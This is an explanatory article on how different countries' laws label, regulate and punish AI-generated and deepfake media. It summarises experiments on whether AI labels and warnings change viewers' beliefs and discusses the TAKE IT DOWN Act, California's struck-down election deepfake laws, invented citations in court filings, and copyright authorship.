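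- If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

These grades reflect uncertainty better than a yes-or-no label, because detectors sometimes flag human work. But a person whose own photograph is labeled "suspected" AI may still lose credibility. A user's admission of AI use leads only to a "possibly" label, which is odd because such admissions are usually believable.

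Chinese users, including private individuals, must declare AI-made content when they post it. A user can ask a provider for a version without a visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's own labeling duty. The provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months, which lets the authorities trace the user if the unlabeled version causes trouble.

India's amended IT rules, in force since February 20, 2026, come closest to requiring disclosure regardless of whether AI was used. They cover audio and visual content artificially or algorithmically created or altered "using a computer resource", if it depicts a person or event in a way that people are likely to mistake for the real thing. The hand-spliced fake speech, which the AI Act's labeling duty doesn't cover, could fit this definition. Routine editing in good faith is exempt. Large social media platforms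 must ask users whether their posts are synthetic, take technical steps to verify the answers, and label synthetic posts. An earlier draft required the label to fill at least 10% of the picture, but the final rules only require it to be prominent.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 22, 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users in advance that a product or service uses it and to indicate that its outputs are AI-generated. If an output is hard to distinguish from reality, they must make clear to people that it is AI-generated, with more flexibility for artistic works. These duties apply to companies that supply AI products and services, so a film studio that only uses a video generator has no labeling duty under the Act. Fines are at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

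To see how much these choices matter, suppose again that a hobbyist makes the fake speech with a popular video generator and posts it on a large social network.

| Law | Covers text? | Who must visibly label the hobbyist's video? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Nobody |
| California | No | Nobody, but from 2027 the platform must show any surviving origin data |
| China | Yes | The provider, unless the hobbyist opts out, and the platform |
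| India | No | The provider and the platform |
| South Korea | Yes | The provider |

China's and India's rules make the video more likely to be labeled, because the platform has a duty even if the provider or the hobbyist fails to label it. They also require platforms to judge far more content, which will produce more mistakes. The AI Act doesn't require private users or platforms to label content, which avoids those mistakes but leaves more fakes unlabeled.

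### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories to the Code on November 18, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the marking section and 219 the labeling section, so 56 had signed both. Local offices of just two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media, account for 14 of the labeling signatures.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code's marking section. Midjourney, SpaceXAI and Adobe have not. Adobe co-founded C2PA, so a missing signature doesn't mean that a company opposes marking. Companies that haven't signed can comply by other means, but the European Commission warns that national authorities will assess these case by case. Under the guidelines, these companies should compare their methods with the Code's and can expect more requests for information.

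Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency may require Meta to change the metadata it uses. The Code requires signed metadata that follows established standards, and in March 2026 Meta was still using the ordinary metadata field described earlier. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, however, Reinisch (2026) presents the signature as a continuation of the labeling policy Meta announced in February 2024.

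There is little evidence yet on whether companies comply. In 2025, Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38% had adequate machine-readable marks. Their study predates the duty, so it is useful only as a baseline. The more recent audits described above tested whether platforms label marked files, which the AI Act doesn't require them to do. An audit of compliance with the Act would have to generate content with many companies' tools and check each file for both layers.

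National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50, and the EU's AI Office supervises providers that build systems on their own models. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. No authority seems to have announced a fine under Article 50 by early December 2026. It is too soon to conclude much from this, because the grace period for marking the output of older systems ended only on December 2.

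## Do labels on AI-made media help people judge it?

Labeling laws assume that labels help viewers, either by telling them how content was made or by warning them that it could mislead them. These aims can conflict. Suppose a health agency has a model draw a chart of measles cases from correct figures, and somebody writes a post, without AI, claiming that the vaccine caused the outbreak. The chart should have an AI label, and the post should have a warning. A reader who mistakes the label for a warning will distrust the chart, and a reader who takes a missing label as approval will trust the post.

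### Labels and warnings compared

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested both kinds of notice on 7,579 Americans in late 2023 (*Labeling AI-generated media online*, 2025). Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading, either alone or with a small banner underneath. After a distracting task, they rated how much they believed the post's claim. In the first of two experiments, a banner reading "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile. A banner reading "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 standard deviations.

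In the first experiment in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), about 2,000 Americans each saw 16 headlines, half of them true and half false. ChatGPT had written half of each kind. Participants rated either how accurate the headlines were or how willing they were to share them. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), showed Instagram-style posts to 877 Germans and asked whether the pictured events had really happened.

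| Experiment | Effect of "AI-generated" | Effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first | −0.14 standard deviations | "Manipulated" −0.27, "False" −0.23 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, second | −0.18 standard deviations | "Misleading" −0.14 |
| Altay and Gilardi, first | −2.66 percentage points | "False" −9.33 |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | −0.27 standard deviations | "Misleading" −0.28 |

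"False" had more than three times the effect of "AI-generated" for headlines, but "Misleading" had no more effect than "AI-generated" for images. This is probably partly because "Misleading" is vaguer than "False". In the German experiment, the small print under "Misleading" also told people that the post contained AI-generated media, so the experiment compared an AI label alone with an AI label plus a warning. The warning added almost nothing. In the second American experiment, a banner with both messages lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, the most of any banner.

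The wording of a label matters more if the aim is to stop people from spreading fakes. In both of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, "AI-generated" had no detectable effect on people's stated willingness to share, like or comment on a post. The other three banners in the first experiment reduced stated willingness to share and like. The "AI-generated" label might therefore suit a platform that wants to inform people without discouraging them from sharing harmless AI art, but it is a poor fit for one that relies on labels to limit the spread of a fake election speech.

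These comparisons leave out one cost of warnings. The researchers already knew which content was false, but a platform has to pay someone to find out. Software can add an AI label automatically to any file that carries a mark.

### What labels do to true content

Every image in the American experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief counted as an improvement. Altay and Gilardi included true headlines, and the label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts. It had the same effect when they deliberately put it on human-written headlines. Such a label makes readers more skeptical but no better at telling true from false.

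In a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the US and UK, Altay and Gilardi tested why the label lowered ratings. They told some participants that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its style. They told others that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. The label had no significant effect on either group's ratings. It lowered ratings only among people who were told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and among people who were given no explanation. Readers apparently assume that AI did all the work unless they are told otherwise.

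*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative test for images. It showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the US and EU and asked whether each claim was true. Six posts paired a true claim with an AI-made image, such as one about Lady Gaga appearing in a television series. Six paired a false claim with a real photograph, such as one about an unknown species in Chernobyl. The other 12 paired either a true claim with a real photograph or a false claim with an AI-made image.

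People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the images were labeled, compared with 82.1% when they weren't. But labels also made people doubt true claims with AI images. The study's statistical model implies that labels lowered accuracy on those true claims by roughly five percentage points, while raising it by about three on the false ones. On these rough figures, labels improve people's judgment of posts with AI images only if more than about five in eight of those posts are false. Participants also believed more false claims with real photographs when other posts had labels. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false with labels than without, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

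Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the problem. Participants knew they had to identify false claims, which probably encouraged them to treat labels as hints. The researchers also rewrote captions to create enough true posts with AI images, because few were available.

Findings from other studies differ on how far this problem extends. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments on political news posts, with 11,044 participants, in which labels reduced belief in true claims and willingness to share them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy in a representative British sample but had few broader effects. In *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images changed people's beliefs about who or what had made the images but not about whether they were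 true. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which labels made false science posts seem more credible and true ones less credible. Most studies found the opposite for false content, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

Labels may also affect what people think of whoever used the AI. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) reports that New York University researchers found labels hurt candidates who used AI in their advertisements. A candidate whose AI-made advertisement is honest may therefore be judged more harshly for disclosing the use of AI, as some software engineers are.

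### When viewers know a video is fake

An accurate notice may not cancel the effect of a convincing video, even when people believe the notice. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe. In their second experiment, 86.5% of people who saw it without a notice judged the official guilty because of the video, compared with 47.1% of those who first read that it had been flagged as a deepfake. In a control group, for whom background noise drowned out the confession, the figure was 10.4%.

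The results were similar for a deepfake of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat (87.5% without the notice and 56.0% with it). Some participants may have doubted the notice, but in the first bribery experiment, 28 of the 52 people who agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to find the official guilty.

These groups were small, and the 47.1% figure comes from a group of only 34 people. The official was also fictional, so participants may have treated the video as the only clue in a story rather than as evidence about a real person. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A separate study of politicians makes the finding somewhat more credible. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that deepfakes reduced support for their targets even among viewers who suspected a fake, and that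 fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

Labels on written arguments can have even less effect. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were, although 92.0% of those who saw a label about the author believed it.

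A label has not necessarily failed if readers find an AI-written policy argument just as persuasive after seeing it. The argument can be just as sound if a model wrote it, so its origin gives readers little reason to reject it. A video of a confession, by contrast, is evidence only if the person really confessed. Viewers who learn that a model made the video should give it almost no weight, so it is more troubling that they still rely on it.

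### If only half of AI content has a label

Labels can also affect how people judge posts without them. If people expect AI images to be labeled, they may assume an unlabeled image is real. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by showing each participant six real photographs and six AI images, with labels on only three of the AI images. The unlabeled images seemed slightly more authentic to these participants than to people who had seen no labels. The difference was 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the label's direct effect.

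On the study's scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an AI image's perceived authenticity by 0.091, and seeing labels elsewhere raised the perceived authenticity of unlabeled images by 0.019. With these effects, the average perceived authenticity of AI images would fall by 0.091 if all of them were labeled and by 0.036 if half were. It would rise if fewer than about 17% were labeled. Instagram labeled 14% of AI-made posts in the March 2026 test described earlier, but the increase for unlabeled images would probably be smaller if people saw so few labels.

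The increase in trust may also be partly good, because it was clear for real photographs, where more trust was warranted, but smaller and not statistically significant for unlabeled AI images.

As with missing marks, it matters which images lack labels. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images are AI-made, 40 of those are deceptive, and half of the 200 have labels. If the labels are assigned at random, about 20 of the 900 unlabeled images are deceptive, or 2.2%, compared with 4% of all the images. A viewer is then right to trust unlabeled images a little more. But if everyone who makes a deceptive image avoids labeling it, all 40 are among the unlabeled images (4.4%) and none are among the labeled ones. Viewers who trust unlabeled images more than labeled ones would then be trusting the group that contains all the deceptive images.

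Researchers don't agree on how common this effect is. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabeled headlines, even when they labeled only half of the AI-written ones. *It Works When It Works* may explain such null results. Seeing labels made people more inclined to think an unlabeled AI image was authentic but also more skeptical in general, and the two effects nearly canceled out.

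Putting warnings on some items can also make unmarked items seem more credible. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare their results with 2020 experiments in which Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines. Unmarked headlines gained about a third as much credibility as the marked ones lost. Adding a "verified" notice to headlines that had passed a check largely removed this effect, since readers no longer had to guess what a missing warning meant.

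### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also give people an excuse to deny real recordings. A politician caught on video can claim that AI made the video, and the claim is more plausible if people know that AI could have. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested false claims of misinformation in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about a real scandal, and some then read a statement from the politician dismissing the story as misinformation. When the scandal was reported in writing, the statement reduced opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points, according to Brookings' summary of the research, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. The claims were largely ineffective against video, although in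 one experiment politicians gained some support by blaming their opponents.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that a politician can benefit from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. They showed 182 German-speaking participants, most of them students, real footage of an American state politician slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement that either called the video a deepfake or apologized. They rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 out of 7 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology.

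The two findings may differ because the experiments compared the lie with different responses. The German experiment compared it with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk and so is easy for a lie to outperform. Schiff and colleagues' video experiments compared it with saying nothing. In the German experiment, the belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the lie's advantage, and much of the rest may have come from the damage done by confessing. But some of the American participants had probably seen the videos before, which would have made a denial harder to believe, and all these experiments predate the best current video generators.

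A mistaken notice could lead people to dismiss real evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky also showed some participants a real video of an actor playing the corrupt official and falsely told them it had been flagged as a deepfake. The share who found the official guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. In the experiment with the influencer, the drop was much smaller and could have been due to chance. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also made people less sure of the official's guilt, though it didn't make them think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings.

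AI labels do little to help someone show that their recording is genuine, since so many AI videos have no label either. A signed record from a camera is better evidence. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest paying more attention to certifying authentic content, citing YouTube, which displays "Captured with a camera" when a video's C2PA record supports it.

### Do people notice and understand labels?

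Some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study said they had missed the banner at first, even though they were looking at a single post. People scrolling through a feed will probably miss labels more often. Höltervennhoff and colleagues labeled every image correctly for one group, yet 67.3% of that group thought they had noticed unlabeled AI images, and 48.9% thought some human-made images had a wrong label. The questions may have prompted these answers. Of all the participants who saw labels, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms.

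*Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) compared ten label designs with 911 participants. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, all ten led people to believe that AI had made or edited the content, but people trusted some labels more than others. They trusted a design that mentioned "Content Credentials" most. No design significantly changed how people engaged with posts, although Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two newer studies in which engagement with labeled content fell.

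People can trust Content Credentials without understanding them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a 2023 study of similar indicators by K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues, in which participants confused the credibility of the provenance record with that of the content. The signed photograph of a deepfake described earlier could fool someone who makes this mistake.

The wording of a label can also mislead people. In 2023 research by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, people correctly understood "AI generated" to describe how content was made, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. A platform that labels a harmless edit "manipulated" may therefore accuse an honest person of deception. More detailed labels seem to help. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), people found detailed labels on AI images clearer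 and more trustworthy than basic ones, and engaged with the posts just as much.

Readers can recognize one of the EU's icons more easily than they can draw the right conclusion from it. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that many readers will think the icon showing only the letters "AI" means that a model did everything. "AI modified" is more precise, but readers can't tell from it whether a newspaper's software removed a crowd of counter-demonstrators or changed something trivial. A caption reading "AI removed people from this photograph" would help them judge the picture.

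## How do laws that target the harm, whatever the tool, work?

An accurate "AI-generated" label does little to help someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic video, because the harm comes from publishing it without consent and would be much the same if somebody had made the fake by hand. Laws on fraud, defamation and impersonation already define a wrong by what it does to people, whatever the tool, and most are far older than generative AI.

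In early 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong sent $25 million to criminals who had used AI to imitate the company's chief financial officer on a video call. Fraud law covers this however the criminals made the video, because they lied to get money. *The Deepfake Challenge* (Ball, 2024) cites figures that put deepfakes at 2.6% of online fraud in 2023, so a law against only AI fraud would have missed the other 97.4%.

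Ball would rather punish people who maliciously distribute deepfakes than require technical safeguards such as watermarks, but finds gaps in existing law. Some US states recognize no right of privacy, or no right to control the use of one's likeness. Others protect only public figures, cover only commercial misuse, or cover a person's image but not their voice. Someone who clones a former partner's voice to humiliate them, without making money from it, might break none of these laws.

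Older laws can also be a poor fit for new kinds of fakes. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, a political consultant used an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice to phone voters and urge them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million for falsifying caller ID, which is illegal with or without AI. But in 2025 a state jury acquitted the consultant of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

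### Real and forged images under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It has separate offenses for authentic images and "digital forgeries", so the origin of an image affects only which offense applies.

| | Authentic image of an adult | Digital forgery of an adult |
|---|---|---|
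| Privacy or consent | The publisher knew, or should have known, that the person could expect privacy when someone made or obtained the image | The person did not consent to publication |
| Harm | Intended or caused | Intended or caused |
| Longest prison term for publishing | 2 years | 2 years |
| Longest prison term for threatening to publish | 2 years | 18 months |

The difference in privacy conditions makes sense, because nobody can expect privacy in a scene that never took place. The shorter term for threats is harder to justify, because a convincing forgery can frighten a victim as much as a real photograph. For both kinds of image, prosecutors must also prove that what the image shows is not a matter of public concern and that the person had not voluntarily exposed it in a public or commercial setting. If the person is under 18, consent is irrelevant, and prosecutors must instead prove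 that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or had a sexual purpose. The maximum sentence for publishing also rises to three years.

A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone created or altered with software, AI or "any other computer-generated or technological means", so a fake made by hand in Photoshop counts. The image must also look authentic enough that a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture, which excludes cartoons and crude fakes.

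This test could cause problems in court. The Act doesn't specify whether a visible "AI-generated" label would make an image distinguishable from a real one. If it did, people could escape prosecution by labeling the forgeries they publish, although the label would do little to reduce the victim's humiliation. Victims may also notice flaws that strangers would miss. Peter Beck of the newsletter Court Watch reported that in the first case under the Act, one woman could tell some images were fake because they looked glossy and the body was not like hers.

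Origin can matter more when the harm depends on whether a real person was involved. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, mentions an August 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse material at home if it depicts no real child. A prosecutor in a home-possession case may therefore have to prove that the child is real, so a law about harm can still require evidence of origin.

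### Removal within 48 hours

The Act also requires online platforms that mainly host users' content to remove intimate images on request. Websites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images have the same duty, while email and broadband providers are exempt. A request must contain:

- a signature from the person depicted or their representative
- enough information for the platform to find the image
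- a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the person did not consent
- contact details

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. A cropped copy is arguably not identical, so the victim may have to file another request. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) notes that a recent amendment to a British bill sets the same deadline.

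The duty to remove nonconsensual images is more practical than a duty to find and label every AI image, at least when the victim learns that the image exists. Consent is no easier to see in a picture than AI origin, but the person depicted knows whether they consented and has a strong reason to tell the platform if they didn't. The person who knows that an image was made with AI often wants to hide that fact.

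It is unclear whether the removal duty covers forgeries. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that the criminal sections distinguish "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", while the removal section mentions only the former. A court could conclude that Congress left forgeries out. However, the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which supports reading the duty to cover both. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the duty, seems to accept that reading. It has warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes, that they appear to be breaking the law by not providing a way to request removal.

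The removal duty is also broader than the crime because it has no exception for matters of public concern. Suppose a newspaper's social media account posts a leaked intimate photograph that proves a minister lied about an affair. Publishing it may be legal, but the platform would apparently still have to remove it if the minister sent a valid request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warns that people could use the removal process against lawful satire and journalism.

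The procedure does little to discourage false removal requests. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), platforms don't have to verify a claim or the claimant's identity, and the Act has no penalty for knowingly false requests. Unlike US copyright law, it also gives the person who posted the image no process for contesting the removal.

Platforms have little financial reason to resist a doubtful request. The Act protects them from liability for removing an image in good faith if the circumstances make it look unlawful, even if it turns out to be legal. Wrongly leaving an image up can bring a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. Suppose a platform believes a request has a 1% chance of being genuine and expects the full penalty if it refuses a genuine one. Refusing would then cost it about $531 on average, probably much more than it would lose by deleting one post. The real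 figure is lower because the FTC won't pursue every failure, but the incentive still favors removal.

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that these images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". This prediction is based on the Act's design, and nobody can test it without figures on what platforms remove. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks companies to publish those figures.

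Congress could reduce the risk without slowing removal. Every hour an intimate image stays online gives people more time to copy it, so it makes sense for platforms to remove it first and investigate later. They could then let the poster object, and restore the image if the request proves false. For most lawful images, a few days offline would do less damage than permanent deletion.

### Enforcement in 2026

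The FTC began enforcing the removal duty on May 19, 2026. Its announcement lists 15 companies that its chairman had reminded of the deadline, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). Victims can use a government website to report platforms that ignore their requests. The FTC was still promoting the site in September in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

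The first criminal conviction came in April. According to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, James Strahler sent real and AI-made nude images to harass at least six women. He demanded real nude photographs from the women's mothers and threatened to circulate AI-made images of their daughters if they refused. In September, a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

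That sentence is weak evidence about the Act, because Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, and the Act's maximum for forgeries of adults is two years. Still, the case illustrates the advantage of covering both kinds of image, since a law against only AI-made images would not have covered part of his campaign.

The Strahler case also shows how late criminal law can respond to harm. Local police first arrested Strahler in January 2025, and more women reported harassment before the FBI arrested Strahler that June. Congress passed the Act between the two arrests, and Ohio had no law specifically about deepfakes. Strahler was sentenced 20 months after the first arrest.

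By July, Beck had found two other federal defendants charged under the Act. Prosecutors accuse a 51-year-old of posting fakes of famous women on a page with at least 2.1 million visits, and a 20-year-old of publishing about 113 albums that depicted at least 50 women. In June, the US government announced that it had seized two websites that hosted sexual deepfakes. Beck concludes that the Act is useful against prolific offenders but doubts that it can prevent more isolated abuse by, for example, a classmate or former partner.

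Such abuse seems to be common. A letter to Meta that Senator Wyden's office (2026) published on November 18 cites a 2025 survey in which 6% of young people said someone had targeted them with AI-made intimate images. It also cites a study by AI Forensics that linked a network of 444 apps to more than 84,000 ads on Meta's platforms since January. Some of the apps hid their sexual deepfake features from users who had not arrived through an ad.

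A state can try to act earlier by banning the tools. Minnesota has passed a law against "nudification" technology, and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick, who runs Techdirt, condemns the apps but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Banning tools can prevent harm that the TAKE IT DOWN Act only punishes, but lawmakers have to define the banned tools without including ordinary image editors. A narrower approach would be to prosecute companies that knowingly sell or advertise a tool for making nude images of people without their consent.

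### Why California's election laws failed

Intimate images suit laws about harm because they have an identifiable victim and rarely contribute to public debate. Fake videos of politicians are much harder to regulate. California passed two laws on them in 2024. AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against people who distributed deceptive audio or video about elections, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content.

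AB 2839 was a hybrid rule. It applied to media that someone had intentionally created or modified digitally, so AI was only one of the tools it covered. The media also had to seem authentic to a reasonable person and be likely either to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects or to undermine confidence in an election. The fake speech in which a politician withdraws from an election would have met these requirements. So would a version spliced from real footage with editing software, but not a written post making the same false claim.

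Christopher Kohls, who made a parody campaign ad that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). Mendez agreed that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But a law that restricts speech because of its content must also use the least restrictive means available, and AB 2839 did not.

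Mendez objected to several features of the law:

- It applied only to certain political topics.
- It penalized fakes that could hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one.
- Candidates could post deceptive media about themselves with a disclaimer, while most other people could not.
- It required only that harm be "reasonably likely", whereas fraud requires that somebody actually rely on the lie or suffer from it.
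- Anyone who received the content could sue, even over a repost, whereas defamation law limits lawsuits to the people harmed.

None of these problems came from singling out AI. If California had removed the condition about digital media, the law would have covered written lies too and restricted more political speech.

The labeling requirement was the part most closely connected to origin. It exempted satire only if the work carried a notice of digital manipulation. In an earlier order, Mendez found that, at the required size, the text would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video. A smaller notice would have been less of a burden, though satirists might still object to having to explain the joke.

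Mendez suggested narrower laws. California could prohibit false statements about when, where or how to vote, or falsehoods that actually intimidate voters or interfere with voting. It could also let only the injured candidates sue. Mendez also noted that defamation law already protects people's reputations.

The fake withdrawal speech shows a weakness in relying on defamation law. Withdrawing from an election isn't disgraceful, so the video could make the politician lose the election without damaging their reputation. A law limited to false claims about easily checked facts, such as the date of the election or whether a candidate is still running, might cover the speech without making courts judge political opinions. Even so, a court is unlikely to decide a lawsuit before people vote.

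Mendez also considered fact-checks and notes from other users a less restrictive alternative. California's expert replied that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly to counteract. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments with a fake confession, described earlier, give some support to the claim that deepfakes are sticky, but a law can fail the constitutional test even if the alternatives are imperfect.

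AB 2655 failed because Mendez ruled that a federal law, Section 230, overrides it. Section 230 generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) states that the court did not need to decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment. The Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) nevertheless described both this law and the other one as failing on constitutional grounds. California agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against online services, but the agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

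Courts have been more willing to uphold laws on intimate images, which also restrict speech because of its content. According to the Congressional Research Service, the highest courts of six states have upheld such laws against free-speech challenges, mostly under the same strict test that AB 2839 failed. Those laws generally require proof of what the publisher knew or intended and make exceptions for matters of public concern. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal offenses have similar limits, but its removal duty is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. Congress also did not specify how the Act interacts with Section 230, so platforms might argue that Section 230 protects them from the FTC.

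### Invented citations in court

Courts have had to choose between the same kinds of rules for court filings. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge didn't need a rule about AI because there was already an accountability rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law.

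Some judges added rules about AI anyway. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human would check any text it drafted. Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, required lawyers to disclose any use of AI in preparing a filing and to certify that they had verified every citation. Baylson's disclosure rule, read literally, could cover a spelling checker. His certification rule does more to prevent false citations, and it would be just as useful for filings prepared without AI.

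In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate like Starr's. After receiving public comments, it decided in June 2024 not to adopt a special rule. It reminded lawyers that they must already check their filings and warned that using AI would not excuse misconduct.

Invented citations have continued to appear. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of cases from courts around the world passed 500 entries in late 2025. It can't show whether disclosure orders work, because it includes only cases in which a court noticed or discussed the problem. A judge who asks about AI may also look harder for invented citations, so an effective order could increase the number of known cases. A better test would be to check every citation in random samples of filings from similar courts with and without disclosure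 orders.

Disclosure alone would probably bring little benefit. Lawyers who don't check whether the cases they cite exist may not read a judge's special instructions carefully either. Clerks can look up a citation in a legal database in about a minute, which is quicker than finding out who wrote the brief. Checking whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument takes longer, but human lawyers get that wrong too.

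Kohls also sued over Minnesota's election-deepfake law. An expert on misinformation defended the law in a sworn statement that cited two academic articles AI had invented. In January 2025, the judge excluded the statement because the errors had destroyed the expert's credibility.

### Machine-made evidence and suspected deepfakes

Evidence raises a harder problem, because a judge can't look up a recording in a database. Two draft changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence address different parts of it. Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone agrees a machine produced, such as a program's estimate of a car's speed from a video. An expert who gave that estimate in court would have to show that it rested on sufficient data and reliable methods. Without the new rule, a party might avoid that requirement by presenting the program's output without an expert.

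Rule 707 would apply the same reliability standards to the machine's output, with an exemption for simple scientific instruments. It is a hybrid rule because it applies only to machine output but tests that output for reliability. The origin is easy to establish here because the party offering the evidence wants credit for the program's analysis. The federal courts published the draft in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. When the draft was published, the earliest it could take effect was December 2027.

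Draft Rule 901(c) concerns evidence that one party suspects is a deepfake. Normally, the party offering a recording only has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic. Under the draft, as Katz explains, an opponent who alleges fabrication must first produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the recording must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. If the judge thinks a recording has a 40% chance of being real, but that a reasonable jury could find it authentic, the jury would hear it under the normal rule but not under the draft.

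The draft of 901(c) sensibly requires some evidence of fabrication, which protects against people who call every damaging video a deepfake. But it applies only to fabrication with generative AI. If the opponent can show that somebody probably spliced the recording by hand, the ordinary, lower standard still applies, although the recording could mislead the jury in the same way. A rule covering fabrication by any method would remove this difference, and the judge wouldn't have to decide which tool the forger used. Katz still described 901(c) as a working draft in August 2026.

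## Which problems need a rule about origin?

Copyright law needs a rule about origin, although fraud law doesn't. If a person paints a picture and a model happens to generate an identical one, US law protects the painting but not the generated image, even though no expert could tell them apart by looking.

### Who wrote it, in copyright law

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule by applying to register a picture and listing an AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Copyright Office's refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), relying largely on details of the Copyright Act that make no sense for a machine. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026,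 though Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that it could still take up the question in another case.

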